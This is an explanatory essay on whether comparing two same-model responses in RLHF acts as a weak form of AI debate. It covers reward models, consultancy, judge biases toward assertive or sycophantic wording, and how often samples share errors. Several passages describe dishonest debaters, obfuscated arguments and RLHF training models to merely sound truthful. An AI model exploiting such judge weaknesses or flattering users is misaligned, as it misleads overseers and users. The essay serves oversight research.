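# Does comparing two responses from the same model work as a weak form of debate?

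## Comparison training, consultancy and debate

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. For language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, a person usually compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Debate is a proposed training method for questions that people find too hard to judge unaided. Two AI systems argue to win a human judge's verdict, and each can attack what the other has written. In both methods, one judge reads two texts and picks a winner. But the two responses in a comparison often come from one model, may contain the same mistake, and do not reply to each other. The question here is how well such a comparison can still work as a debate.

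### How comparison training works

A language model assigns probabilities to possible responses, and software draws one response from that distribution, so the same prompt can produce different responses. Researchers call the model in training the *policy*, meaning its probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A *same-policy pair* is two responses drawn from one policy, each generated without access to the other. The *judge*, usually a person but sometimes another model, compares them.

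*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow users' requests. They then collect people's preferences between responses and use them to train a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and a single response and outputs a score for the response's quality. Finally, the model from the first step, now called the policy, generates many responses, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. In *Generative Reward Models* (2024), the reward model is a copy of the instruction-trained model with one extra layer on top that turns its internal representation of a text into the score.

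The use of pairs goes back to work on game-playing programs and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long. The contractors marked which clip they preferred, or that the two were equally good, or that they could not compare them. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people found them easier to give than numerical scores in some domains, not because one clip might correct the other.

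To turn verdicts into scores, developers assume a statistical rule called the Bradley-Terry model. Under this rule, the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) is the reward model's score for A, and σ, the sigmoid function, squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1.

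Suppose the prompt asks which planet has the shortest day. Response A names Jupiter, which rotates once in just under ten hours. Response B names Saturn because it spins so fast that it bulges at the equator more than any other planet. B is wrong, although the claim about the bulge is true. If the reward model currently scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5, the gap is 1.5, and the predicted chance that a judge prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)), or about 82%.

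The fitting procedure penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the judge's choice. If the judge picks A, the penalty is about 0.2. If the judge picks B because of the bulge, the penalty is about 1.7, and the procedure lowers A's score and raises B's. The calculation is the same whichever planet really has the shortest day.

Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same 82%. Comparisons therefore determine only the difference between two responses' scores, and two bad responses can produce as clear a preference as two good ones. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

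They also allowed for careless judges by assuming a 10% chance that the judge answers at random. In the planet example, this lowers the predicted preference for A from 82% to about 79%. The allowance covers random errors, but not those of a judge who is reliably convinced by a certain kind of wrong answer, which are the errors that matter for a comparison with debate.

Lambert explains that the trained reward model scores one response at a time, so in the third step the policy earns its reward for each response alone. The two responses are compared only when the judge chooses between them. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy directly on the judge's choices, but they also start from pairs. Lambert also notes that RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics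 where a program can check the answer. Comparisons are used mainly for tasks without such a check, where the judge's mistakes directly affect training.

### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, sort tasks by what a human supervisor can do. Some tasks a person can demonstrate, and a model can copy the demonstration. Others lie beyond the person's own ability, though the person can still tell a good attempt from a bad one, and Irving and colleagues place training on human preferences at this level. Harder still are tasks where an answer may have a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A system could point such flaws out, but an alleged flaw may itself be mistaken, so someone has to be able to answer the criticism, and then to answer the answer. They propose a game to organise this exchange:

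1. Two agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the whole exchange and decides which agent won.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each agent to maximise its chance of winning.

The judge's instruction might be to choose the agent who "said the most useful true thing". After training, the system can stop at the second step and give its answer, because the purpose of the argument is to shape what the agents learn to say.

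The proposal rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this holds, an agent that makes a false statement gives its opponent an easy way to win, so the best strategy for both is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues add that whether it holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues similarly write in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that when people can no longer judge a system's actions efficiently, another superhuman system points out the flaws.

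To show what the extra turns add, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast computer program, H. On its own, H can settle only questions whose answers it can compute directly. With one agent searching for a convincing answer x, it can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H accepts x". They place single-agent reinforcement learning at this level. A two-round debate can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that, for every reply y, H still accepts x", so the answer has to survive the best objection an opponent can find. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory, however long it takes. They offer this as an analogy and do not expect practical machine learning to reach PSPACE.

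In that formula, y ranges over every reply an opponent could give to x, including the one that most weakens x. A second sample from the same policy is another attempt at x, sampled independently of the first, so it does not serve as y.

A bare comparison is nearly enough in one of the paper's examples, where Alice and Bob debate where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. If the judge can reliably rank any two destinations, the debate can end there, because Bob wins whenever he can name somewhere better, so Alice has to open with the best destination. But in the example the judge does not know how long the traveller's passport will take. Alice says that Bali is impossible because the passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. A judge who stopped after the two opening answers would have chosen Bali, and one who stopped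 after Alice's objection would have chosen Alaska. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) uses the same example to distinguish asking judges whether they prefer A or B from asking which they prefer in light of an argument. Comparison training asks only the first question, unless the responses happen to contain the argument.

Even in the two-answer version of the holiday debate, Bob hears "Alaska" before he speaks, and he wins by giving a better answer. In a same-policy pair, neither response has a specific answer to beat. If the policy rarely produces "Bali", both samples will probably be "Alaska", and the judge will never learn that a better answer existed.

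There are reasons to doubt the claim about lying. Irving and colleagues worry that a judge may already believe the false statement that opens a debate, and that people tend to judge arguments by their existing beliefs rather than by logic. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, describe a problem that arose when people debated physics puzzles. A dishonest debater could build a long argument whose conclusion both debaters knew was false, but neither could confidently say which step was wrong. Michael and colleagues did not find these "obfuscated arguments" to be a significant problem in their own debates, which were about short stories and let debaters quote from the text. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the original framework assumed an honest debater could simulate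 an AI system for an exponential number of steps. They design protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number, even against a dishonest side that uses exponentially many.

Debate also needs opponents of roughly equal strength, since a much stronger debater could tell lies that the other side cannot refute. The usual way to get equal opponents is to let one model play both sides. Irving and colleagues recommend this, and even suggest that each side could see the other's internal activations, so that in effect one agent competes against itself. Both comparison training and debate may therefore use two texts from the same model. They differ in the task each copy of the model has and what it can see.

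### Consultancy and the worst case of RLHF

Michael and colleagues wanted to measure what an opponent adds for the judge, so they needed a protocol without one, which they called *consultancy*. Their judges answered hard reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories they had not read, and each question came with one correct and one incorrect answer. In a debate, two experts who had read the story defended one answer each. The experts wrote their opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's, and then took turns until the judge ended the session.

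In consultancy, a single expert, the consultant, had to defend one of the two answers, chosen at random with equal odds. The judge could question the consultant between turns. The consultant could write 1,500 characters per turn and each debater 750, so that a round contained the same amount of argument in both protocols.

In the planet question, a consultant who has to defend Saturn can talk about its equatorial bulge, and the judge won't hear about Jupiter's ten-hour day unless they ask the right question. In a debate, the opponent has good reason to mention Jupiter's short day and to add that Saturn bulges partly because of its low density.

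Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst-case variant of RLHF, because in both a non-expert deals with an expert who cannot be trusted. If human judges cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones, RLHF will train a model to sound truthful whether or not it is. They cite sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what the users already believe, as an early form of this problem. Consultancy creates the same danger on purpose, so that an experimenter can see how often a persuasive expert misleads the judge.

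They concede that consultancy differs from RLHF in two ways. The consultant is deliberately dishonest whenever it has to defend the wrong answer, while any dishonesty in RLHF is a side effect of training. The consultant also defends the wrong answer exactly half the time, which makes the comparison with debate fair in their experiments, but a model trained by RLHF may be right more often.

The second concession can be a large one. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran debate and consultancy with language models in every role, and they also adopt the worst-case reading. They add that consultancy is probably a weak baseline because the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time. When their consultant model chose for itself, it picked the correct answer on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. They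 therefore also report *open consultancy*, in which the consultant argues for the answer it believes, and consider it more representative of how oversight would work in training. Open consultancy looks like the better match for an ordinary chatbot that answers as well as it can. The assigned version fits best where a model has learned to mislead, or where the questions are so hard that its own choice is no better than a guess.

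Both of the conceded differences concern the expert's intent to deceive or its error rate, so neither covers how many texts the judge reads. Michael and colleagues write that RLHF uses "scores or rankings" of a model's outputs, and they mention elsewhere that judges give preferences on pairs, but their analogy has only one expert making one case. It suits a judge who scores responses one at a time. A judge who ranks two responses to the planet question sees Jupiter's figure beside the story about Saturn's bulge, and Michael and colleagues do not analyse what that changes. They come closest when they observe that training a debater generalises RLHF, because an exchange of several turns replaces a single response. That observation is about the number of turns, which a second response does not increase if it never replies to the first.

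### Five features that separate the protocols

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) examines *double consultancy*, a protocol between consultancy and debate. The judge reads two one-sided cases together, and the model writes each case without seeing the other. This resembles both a debate that stops after simultaneous opening statements and a comparison of two responses from the same model that are guaranteed to disagree.

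None of these authors sorts the protocols by the five features below. The entries follow from each protocol's rules, and a few need explanation. A second text and a side-by-side verdict usually go together, but a judge may read two responses and still score each on its own. In consultancy, the judge chooses between two answers but reads a case for only one of them. Two responses sampled from the same policy oppose each other only when they happen to disagree. In debate, opposition depends on the design. Irving and colleagues let both agents argue for the same answer, while Michael and colleagues assigned opposite sides. Debaters who write simultaneously see only the earlier rounds, so they first see each other's text in the second round. No protocol directly rewards exposing a flaw, but debaters have a reason to do so because it helps them win the verdict.

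| Feature | Consultancy | Same-policy pair | Double consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second text | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A side-by-side verdict | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Opposing positions | No | Only when the samples disagree | Yes, by assignment | Usually, by assignment |
| Sight of the other text | No | No | No | Yes, for at least one side |
| Reward for exposing the other text's flaws | No | No | No | Yes, through the verdict |

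## What a judge learns from seeing a second response

A second response can help the judge even if it does not answer the first. A judge who is too generous to both responses may still rank them correctly, and a claim that is hard to assess alone may be easy to assess beside a rival claim. If the responses contradict each other, the judge also learns that at least one is wrong. But seeing the responses side by side can also lead the judge to give more weight to differences that don't matter, such as how confident each one sounds.

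### Leniency cancels

Suppose a judge's score for a response x is the sum of four terms:

S(x) = q(x) + c + w·f(x) + e(x)

Here q(x) is the quality of the response, and c is the leniency the judge applies to every response (negative for a harsh judge). f(x) measures a surface feature such as assertive wording, w is the number of points the judge gives per unit of that feature, and e(x) is random noise.

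Take two plainly worded responses with qualities 3 and 6, a judge with a leniency of 4, and a developer who accepts any response that scores at least 5. Leaving noise aside, the scores are 7 and 10, so both responses pass, although the worse one should have failed. In a comparison, the verdict depends on the difference between the scores:

S(A) − S(B) = [q(A) − q(B)] + w·[f(A) − f(B)] + [e(A) − e(B)]

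The leniency c cancels, so the better response wins by 3 points, as it would with a harsh judge. Each response has its own noise, so the noise doesn't cancel. If it is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of about 2.8, and the judge picks the better response about 86% of the time.

This also works if the same judge scores the responses separately, because subtracting 7 from 10 gives the same 3 points. A developer who knew the judge was 4 points too generous could also raise the threshold from 5 to 9, and the worse response would fail. Comparison is more useful when leniency varies between raters or from day to day, so that no single threshold suits every score.

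In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had the language model GPT-4o-mini judge 232 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, from their titles and abstracts. When the model rated each paper alone from 1 to 10, 97% of its ratings fell between 6 and 8. A paper needed a 6 to pass, so the model failed only 4.3% of the papers that human reviewers had scored below 6. When it compared papers two at a time, and the wins were converted into ratings with the Elo system used in chess, it failed 66.4% of those low-scoring papers.

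Yet the two methods matched the human ordering about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.42 for single ratings and 0.41 for Elo. Huang and Zhou then adjusted each method's threshold across all 11,513 scored submissions so that it rejected the same share of papers as the human reviewers had. After that, single ratings agreed with the reviewers' decisions slightly better than Elo did, though neither agreed well. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.11 for single ratings and 0.08 for Elo. Comparison had mainly moved the scores to a more useful part of the scale, and some of that shift came from stretching the Elo ratings to fill the range from 1 to 10.

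### A reference point

The model above assumes that a judge perceives quality equally well whether they see one response or two, but psychologists have found that people often do not. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw only one dictionary tended to offer more for the undamaged one, though that difference was statistically weak. Students who saw both offered clearly more for the larger one.

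Hsee's explanation is that most people can't tell whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. People who see only one option therefore rely on whatever is easy to judge without a comparison. A second option gives them a reference point for features that are hard to judge alone, such as the number of entries.

The planet question works similarly. Suppose one response says Saturn has the shortest day, at about ten and a half hours. Few judges know whether that is short for a planet. But if the other response says Jupiter's day lasts just under ten hours, the judge can see that Saturn's is not the shortest, provided both figures are right.

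A reference point of this kind lets the judge see which option is better, but not whether either is good. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) illustrates this with two business-school applicants who scored 610 and 590 on an admission test. Someone who knows only that higher scores are better can rank the two scores. To tell whether 590 is a good score, they need to know something about other applicants, such as their average score.

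Judging two options side by side is sometimes plainly better than judging them separately. Hsee (1998) found that people who judged dinnerware sets separately valued a set of 24 intact pieces more highly than a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. The preference reversed when people saw both sets. *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (SIPS, 2025) reports a replication with 403 participants, which again found that people undervalued the larger option when they judged it alone. It found weaker evidence that people preferred the larger option when they saw both.

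In other cases it is unclear which judgement to trust. Hsee and colleagues describe an experiment in which people rated settlements of a dispute with a neighbour. When people saw the settlements side by side, 75% found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour more acceptable than $500 each. When people rated them one at a time, 71% found the equal split more acceptable. The comparison drew attention to the extra $100, but a person who cares about fairness may think the separate ratings were right. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, asks whether either way of judging is reliable. According to Conversable Economist's post of the same title (2018), he rejects the assumption that judging options together must be better because it offers more context.

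### Contradictions

When one response names Jupiter and the other names Saturn, a judge who knows no astronomy can still tell that at least one is wrong. The judge also knows to look up how long a day lasts on each planet. The judge would see no sign of an error in a single response that names Saturn, or in two responses that both name it.

This helps only if the judge checks, and we don't yet know how often judges do. Even a judge that notices a flaw may still choose the flawed response. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) had language models describe the strengths and weaknesses of two responses before choosing one, then read 100 cases in which the model chose wrongly. In 64 of them, the model had correctly described what was wrong with the response it then chose.

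### Distractor features

If the worse response in the numerical example had an assertive tone that earned it 5 points, its score would rise from 7 to 12, and it would beat the better response, which still has 10. Subtracting one score from the other removes only the bias they share, so it removes the judge's equal leniency toward both responses but not the 5 points that one of them gained from its tone.

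Separate scoring would also pick the worse response here, 12 to 10, if the judge gave tone the same weight w. Comparison does worse than separate scoring only if the judge gives tone more weight when the responses are side by side. For example, if assertiveness earned only 2 points when the judge read the response alone, the scores would be 9 and 10, and separate scoring would pick the better response.

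*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model judges show this difference. Other language models rewrote existing responses to add one of three "distractors", features that should not affect the verdict. Assertive versions used confident, authoritative phrasing, prolix versions used long sentences and academic vocabulary, and sycophantic versions flattered the user. The rewriting models were told to leave facts and figures unchanged and to keep any mistakes. For example, when a chatbot had answered an arithmetic puzzle with 15 instead of the correct 38, the assertive version began "It is indisputable that 15 people boarded the bus".

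The judges were a small and a large model from each of the Llama (Meta) and Qwen (Alibaba) families. Each judge compared the responses in a pair by reading them in both orders, and could answer A, B or tie. It also gave absolute scores, rating each response separately on a scale from 1 to 7.

The main test used MT-Bench, 80 questions on subjects such as writing, reasoning and mathematics, with answers from six chatbots. Each judge first gave its preference between two answers. Tripathi and colleagues then added a distractor to the losing answer and ran the judge again. On average, the preference flipped in about 35% of cases when judges compared the answers directly and 9% when they scored each answer separately. The three distractors had almost the same effect, and the larger judges were no more resistant than the small ones.

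| Judge | Flips, comparison | Flips, absolute scores | Ties, comparison | Ties, absolute scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 88.0% |

MT-Bench questions are open-ended, so a flip shows that tone changed the verdict but doesn't show that the new verdict was wrong. The tie rates in the table come from a second set of tasks, which had right answers. Each of its 400 prompts combined a question with three formatting instructions, such as the number of paragraphs or the keywords to include. The judges were instructed to consider only the format, and a program could check whether a response had followed the formatting instructions.

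On these tasks, Tripathi and colleagues paired a response that followed all three instructions with one that broke some of them. Without distractors, comparisons and absolute scores both usually identified the better response. When the worse response was also assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if it had broken only one or two instructions. The accuracy of absolute scores hardly changed.

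That result shows that insensitivity alone can't explain the low flip rate under absolute scoring, since insensitive scores would not have kept favoring the response that followed the instructions. Ties may still have lowered the rate, because a judge that gives most responses the same score has few preferences to flip, and the table shows many ties under absolute scoring.

Most MT-Bench pairs come from two different chatbots, whereas the responses in a same-policy pair come from one model and may often be closer in quality. When they are closer, tone can more easily decide the verdict. In the numerical example, assertiveness had to add more than 3 points to change the winner. If the quality scores had been 5 and 6, more than 1 point would have been enough.

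### How far the finding holds

*The Comparative Trap* found a similar pattern a year earlier. Jeong and colleagues used 319 pairs in which the worse response looks polished but does not do what the user asked. GPT-3.5 Turbo identified the better response in 52% of the pairs when it scored each response separately, but in only 36% when it compared them. GPT-4o, a stronger judge, fell only from 88% to 86%.

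On ordinary MT-Bench pairs, comparison did better instead. GPT-4o's verdicts matched human preferences 69% of the time when it compared the responses and 52% when it scored them separately. Jeong and colleagues suggest that comparison supplies useful context when neither response is built to mislead. They also tried having the judge write an assessment of each response alone before comparing the two. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this raised accuracy on the misleading pairs from 68% to 78% but lowered agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench from 67% to 64%.

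Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, had four judge models compare the answers of 12 AI systems with those of a fixed opponent on 24 questions. The judges barely disagreed about which systems were better. Judges disagreed far more in a larger experiment where they scored answers one at a time from 0 to 5. This result is compatible with the finding on distractors, despite appearing to contradict it, because it concerns agreement rather than accuracy. If all four judges favour confident wording, they will agree with one another and may still be wrong. Anand also cautions that the comparison experiment was small, and found that a better scoring prompt made separate scores considerably more reliable.

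The same experiment measured a bias toward the answer shown first, which cannot occur when responses are scored separately. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. In the model, this bias adds a term to the score difference that is unrelated to the quality of either response. Developers can remove most of it by having the judge read each pair in both orders.

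*FairJudge* (2026) addresses the conflict between formats by training a judge model with rewards for consistent verdicts on the same responses, whether it scores or compares them. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, since a judge could favour assertive responses in both formats.

The evidence on human judges is less direct. Tripathi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's ratings and rankings implied inconsistent preferences, but they didn't test people. Weaver and Garcia, in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, ran four studies of how people judge things such as résumés. When people read one résumé, they roughly averaged its contents, so a mildly impressive job listed next to a very impressive one lowered their opinion. When they read two side by side, they added the contents up. If judges treat chatbot responses the same way, comparing two responses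 would reward padding.

Hsee's dictionary study seems to show the opposite, because comparison made people care less about the cover and more about the contents. Perhaps comparison gives more weight to whatever differences it makes visible. Both descriptions listed the number of entries, so the students could compare it directly. A judge reading two chatbot responses can see a difference in tone at once, but may not notice a difference in correctness without checking.

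### Forced choice and ties

If the format has no tie option, the judge has to pick a winner even when the responses are equally good or equally bad. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two OpenAI models judged 29 pairs of responses of similar quality, comparing each pair 50 times and scoring each response 50 times. The average scores of the two sets of responses were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, and the average gap within a pair was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. The judges often picked a winner anyway. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair went against the majority verdict, and for 28% of the pairs the figure was above 20%. The study is small and both judges come from one company, but it shows that a judge can seem to firmly prefer one of two responses that it scores almost equally.

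People may also exaggerate small differences when they see two options together. In *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, Anvari, Olsen and colleagues reran experiments in which people predicted how happy they would be with outcomes such as selling 80 or 160 copies of a book. Those who considered the outcomes together overestimated the difference in happiness. The *Distinction Bias* entry in FORRT's database of replications lists the overall result as mixed.

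The harm from forcing judges to choose between equally good responses depends on how they break the tie. Suppose a developer collects 100 pairs of equal quality, and in each pair one response is more assertive. If the judges choose at random, the assertive responses win about 50 times, and the reward model scores the two kinds of response about equally. If the judges choose the assertive response 70 times, their preference for assertiveness becomes part of the reward, and the Bradley-Terry rule gives assertive responses a lead of ln(70/30), or about 0.85 points.

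A tie option can prevent this if judges use it. The developer can count a tie as half a win for each response, so that the fitting penalty is lowest when the reward model gives both the same score. Tripathi and colleagues offered judges a tie option on pairs that followed the format equally well, but the judges chose it in only 2% to 7% of cases.

Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, found a similar reluctance on questions that divide people, such as whether a large social circle is better than a few close friends. Five language models often stayed neutral when they answered such questions themselves with a neutral option in the prompt. They took a side much more often when they judged two written cases, one for each side, even though the prompt allowed a tie. Scoring the cases separately did not fix this. When Radharapu and colleagues replaced the cases with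 a bare "yes" and "no", GPT-4o's judgements became overwhelmingly neutral, which suggests that it had been responding to how well each case was written.

Even when a judge uses ties properly, a tie doesn't show whether both responses are good or both are bad, unless the judge also has a "both bad" option. The table shows what a judge who is not lenient, makes no random errors and is not swayed by surface features would report, if a response needs a quality of at least 5 to be acceptable.

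| Qualities of A and B | Forced choice | With "tie" | With "tie" and "both bad" | Absolute scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 8 | A or B at random | Tie | Tie | 8 and 8 |
| 2 and 2 | A or B at random | Tie | Both bad | 2 and 2 |
| 2 and 3 | B | B | Both bad | 2 and 3 |
| 3 and 6 | B | B | B | 3 and 6 |

A "both bad" verdict shows the developer that the policy has no acceptable answer, but it leaves out that 3 is better than 2. That ranking is useful because training can improve a poor policy by favouring its less bad responses. The judge could therefore pick the better response and also mark whether it is acceptable.

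Absolute scores preserve every distinction in the table, but the judge's leniency affects them again. With the leniency of 4 from the first example, two responses of quality 2 would each score 6 and pass. The same judge would never mark them "both bad" either, because that verdict also depends on a fixed standard. To measure a judge's leniency, a developer has to include some responses of known quality.

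## How often two samples disagree, and what happens when they share an error

Debate experiments such as the one by Michael and colleagues assign debaters opposite answers, so the debaters always contradict each other. Comparison training doesn't assign answers, so two samples from one policy disagree only by chance. At the same overall error rate, they disagree more often if the policy makes occasional mistakes on every prompt than if it nearly always fails on certain prompts.

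### How many pairs are mixed

Suppose every response is either right or wrong, and on a given prompt the policy's response is wrong with probability p. The two samples are independent, so the chances multiply:

- Both responses are wrong with probability p².
- Both are right with probability (1 − p)².
- One is right and the other wrong with probability 2p(1 − p).

Only the last case, a *mixed pair*, lets the judge favour a correct response over an incorrect one. Mixed pairs are most common when p is 0.5, making up half of all pairs, and become rare as p approaches 0 or 1.

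Developers collect comparisons on many prompts, and p differs from prompt to prompt. Let m be the average of p, and let Var(p) be its variance, which measures how much the error rate varies between prompts. The average of p² is m² + Var(p), so:

Share of mixed pairs = 2(m(1 − m) − Var(p))

Share of pairs with both wrong = m² + Var(p)

Two policies with almost the same average error rate can therefore produce very different pairs of responses. In the table, one policy is wrong 30% of the time on every prompt, while the other is wrong 95% of the time on 30% of the prompts and 2% of the time on the rest.

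| | Even errors | Concentrated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average error rate | 30% | 29.9% |
| Var(p) | 0 | 0.18 |
| Mixed pairs | 42% | 5.6% |
| Both wrong | 9% | 27.1% |
| Both right | 49% | 67.3% |

These policies would score nearly the same on a benchmark, but out of 10,000 comparisons, the policy with even errors produces 4,200 mixed pairs and the policy with concentrated errors produces only about 560. About half of those 560 come from prompts that the policy nearly always gets right. In the 3,000 comparisons on prompts it usually gets wrong, about 285 pairs are mixed and 2,700 contain two wrong responses.

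The formula assumes that the samples are independent once the prompt is fixed. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) supports this for questions that ask for a rough numerical estimate. Once each question's average error was subtracted, the remaining errors of two samples were almost uncorrelated (−0.010 to +0.032). Without that subtraction, the errors of two samples from one model had a correlation of 0.906 across questions, so thirty samples carried about as much information as 1.1 independent ones. For comparison, the right-or-wrong outcomes of two samples from the policy with concentrated errors have a correlation of Var(p) / (m(1 − m)), or about 0.87.

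Larger models can show the same pattern. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed data from 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, who sampled 50 answers to each question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level, four-option science questions, GPT-4.1 gave its most common answer to a question in 89% of samples on average, but that answer was right only 48% of the time.

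These figures limit how many mixed pairs GPT-4.1 could have produced. If 89% of the answers to a question agree, two random answers match at least 0.89², or 79%, of the time. Averaged over questions, two samples would therefore differ at most about 21% of the time. A model that was wrong half the time on every question would have produced mixed pairs about 50% of the time.

Part of this agreement came from the multiple-choice format. When Ding shuffled the options on a smaller set of questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content on only 56% of them, so the model was partly responding to an option's position. Ding also couldn't verify which model versions the participants had used, although agreement was again 89% in a small rerun with a recorded version.

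Real responses often make many claims, and the calculation applies to each claim separately. If a response makes ten independent claims, each with a 5.6% chance of being right in one sample and wrong in the other, about 44% of pairs differ on at least one claim. Long responses therefore give the judge more to compare, but one correct claim may not decide which response wins.

### What training learns from a shared error

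Suppose both responses to the planet question name Saturn, and the judge prefers the one with the more assertive tone. To see what the reward model learns from this, imagine that it calculates a score from two features:

r(x) = a·E(x) + b·T(x)

Here E(x) is 1 if the response names Saturn and 0 otherwise, T(x) measures how assertive it is, and a and b are weights that the reward model learns. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, only the difference between the scores matters:

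r(A) − r(B) = b·[T(A) − T(B)]

Both responses name Saturn, so the Saturn term cancels. The comparison can therefore change b, the weight on tone, but it doesn't lower a, the weight on the wrong answer. A real reward model is a neural network with no separate weight for Saturn, but it has the same limitation, because adding the same number of points to every response that names Saturn would not change the fitting penalty for this comparison.

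The label can still be useful. One of the two responses may explain its reasoning more clearly, or include the correct length of Saturn's day, and training should favour that response. But the label is the same whether the judge chose a better explanation or a more assertive tone.

When a judge must choose between two wrong responses, the resulting label still changes the policy. Training on tasks with checkable answers can avoid this. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a program marks a small model's answers to school mathematics problems, and the training algorithm compares the rewards within each group of eight samples. If all eight are wrong, their rewards are equal and the group has no effect on training. With one prompt format, the model was right only 0.08% of the time, so about 99.4% of groups would have been entirely wrong. With another, it was right 18.3%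 of the time, and 80% of groups had unequal rewards and so could affect training.

A defender of comparison training could reply that the reward model is trained on all prompts together. On some other questions about planets, the policy's samples will disagree, and judges may learn to prefer responses that quote and compare the relevant figures. The reward model could then give a high score to a response that compares the day lengths of Jupiter and Saturn, even if no judge saw such a response. The policy also generates many responses during reinforcement learning. If it is right only 5% of the time, a batch of 64 responses has a 96% chance of including a correct one that the reward model could score highly.

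An RLHF reward model may also have learned the true answers during its earlier training, as Fabien Roger notes in *Open consultancy*, a post about letting untrusted AI systems choose which answer to defend. He adds that this can't help with questions whose answers people don't know, which are the questions debate is supposed to handle.

Correction from other prompts also has limits. A general habit, such as comparing figures before answering, can carry over from one prompt to another, but the correct value of an isolated fact usually can't. The reward model and the policy often start from the same model, so both may contain the same false fact. The policy also has to produce a correct response at least sometimes. If it did so once in 10,000 samples, a batch of 64 would contain a correct response less than 1% of the time.

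It is unclear how much correction carries over in practice. The argument is more convincing when the policy's errors are spread evenly, because the reward model then has thousands of mixed pairs to learn from. When the errors are concentrated, it has to learn the correction from 560 mixed pairs, while about 2,700 other pairs train it to favor some difference between two wrong responses.

### The same wrong answer or two different ones

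Two wrong responses can agree or conflict, though on a yes-or-no question they always agree. If both wrongly name Saturn, the judge may take their agreement as confirmation. If one names Saturn and the other Neptune, the judge can see that at least one answer is wrong, but choosing either still rewards a wrong answer.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often two wrong answers from one model match. The main experiment used two sizes of Qwen3, an Alibaba model family that can answer with or without first writing out its reasoning. This made it possible to test the effect of reasoning without changing the model. Each model answered every problem eight times.

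If n of the eight answers are wrong, and n_a of those give the particular answer a, the chance that two wrong answers match is:

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

For example, if four samples answer 12, two answer 15 and the other two are correct, C is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5), or 47%. The table gives the average C over problems with at least two wrong answers, for the models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters.

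| Benchmark | Answer format | Without reasoning (8B / 32B) | With reasoning (8B / 32B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Open | 38% / 30% | 51% / 49% |
| AIME | Open | 14% / 10% | 26% / 19% |
| AMC | Open | 22% / 16% | 25% / 59% |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 options | 65% / 61% | 77% / 74% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 options | 60% / 59% | 75% / 77% |

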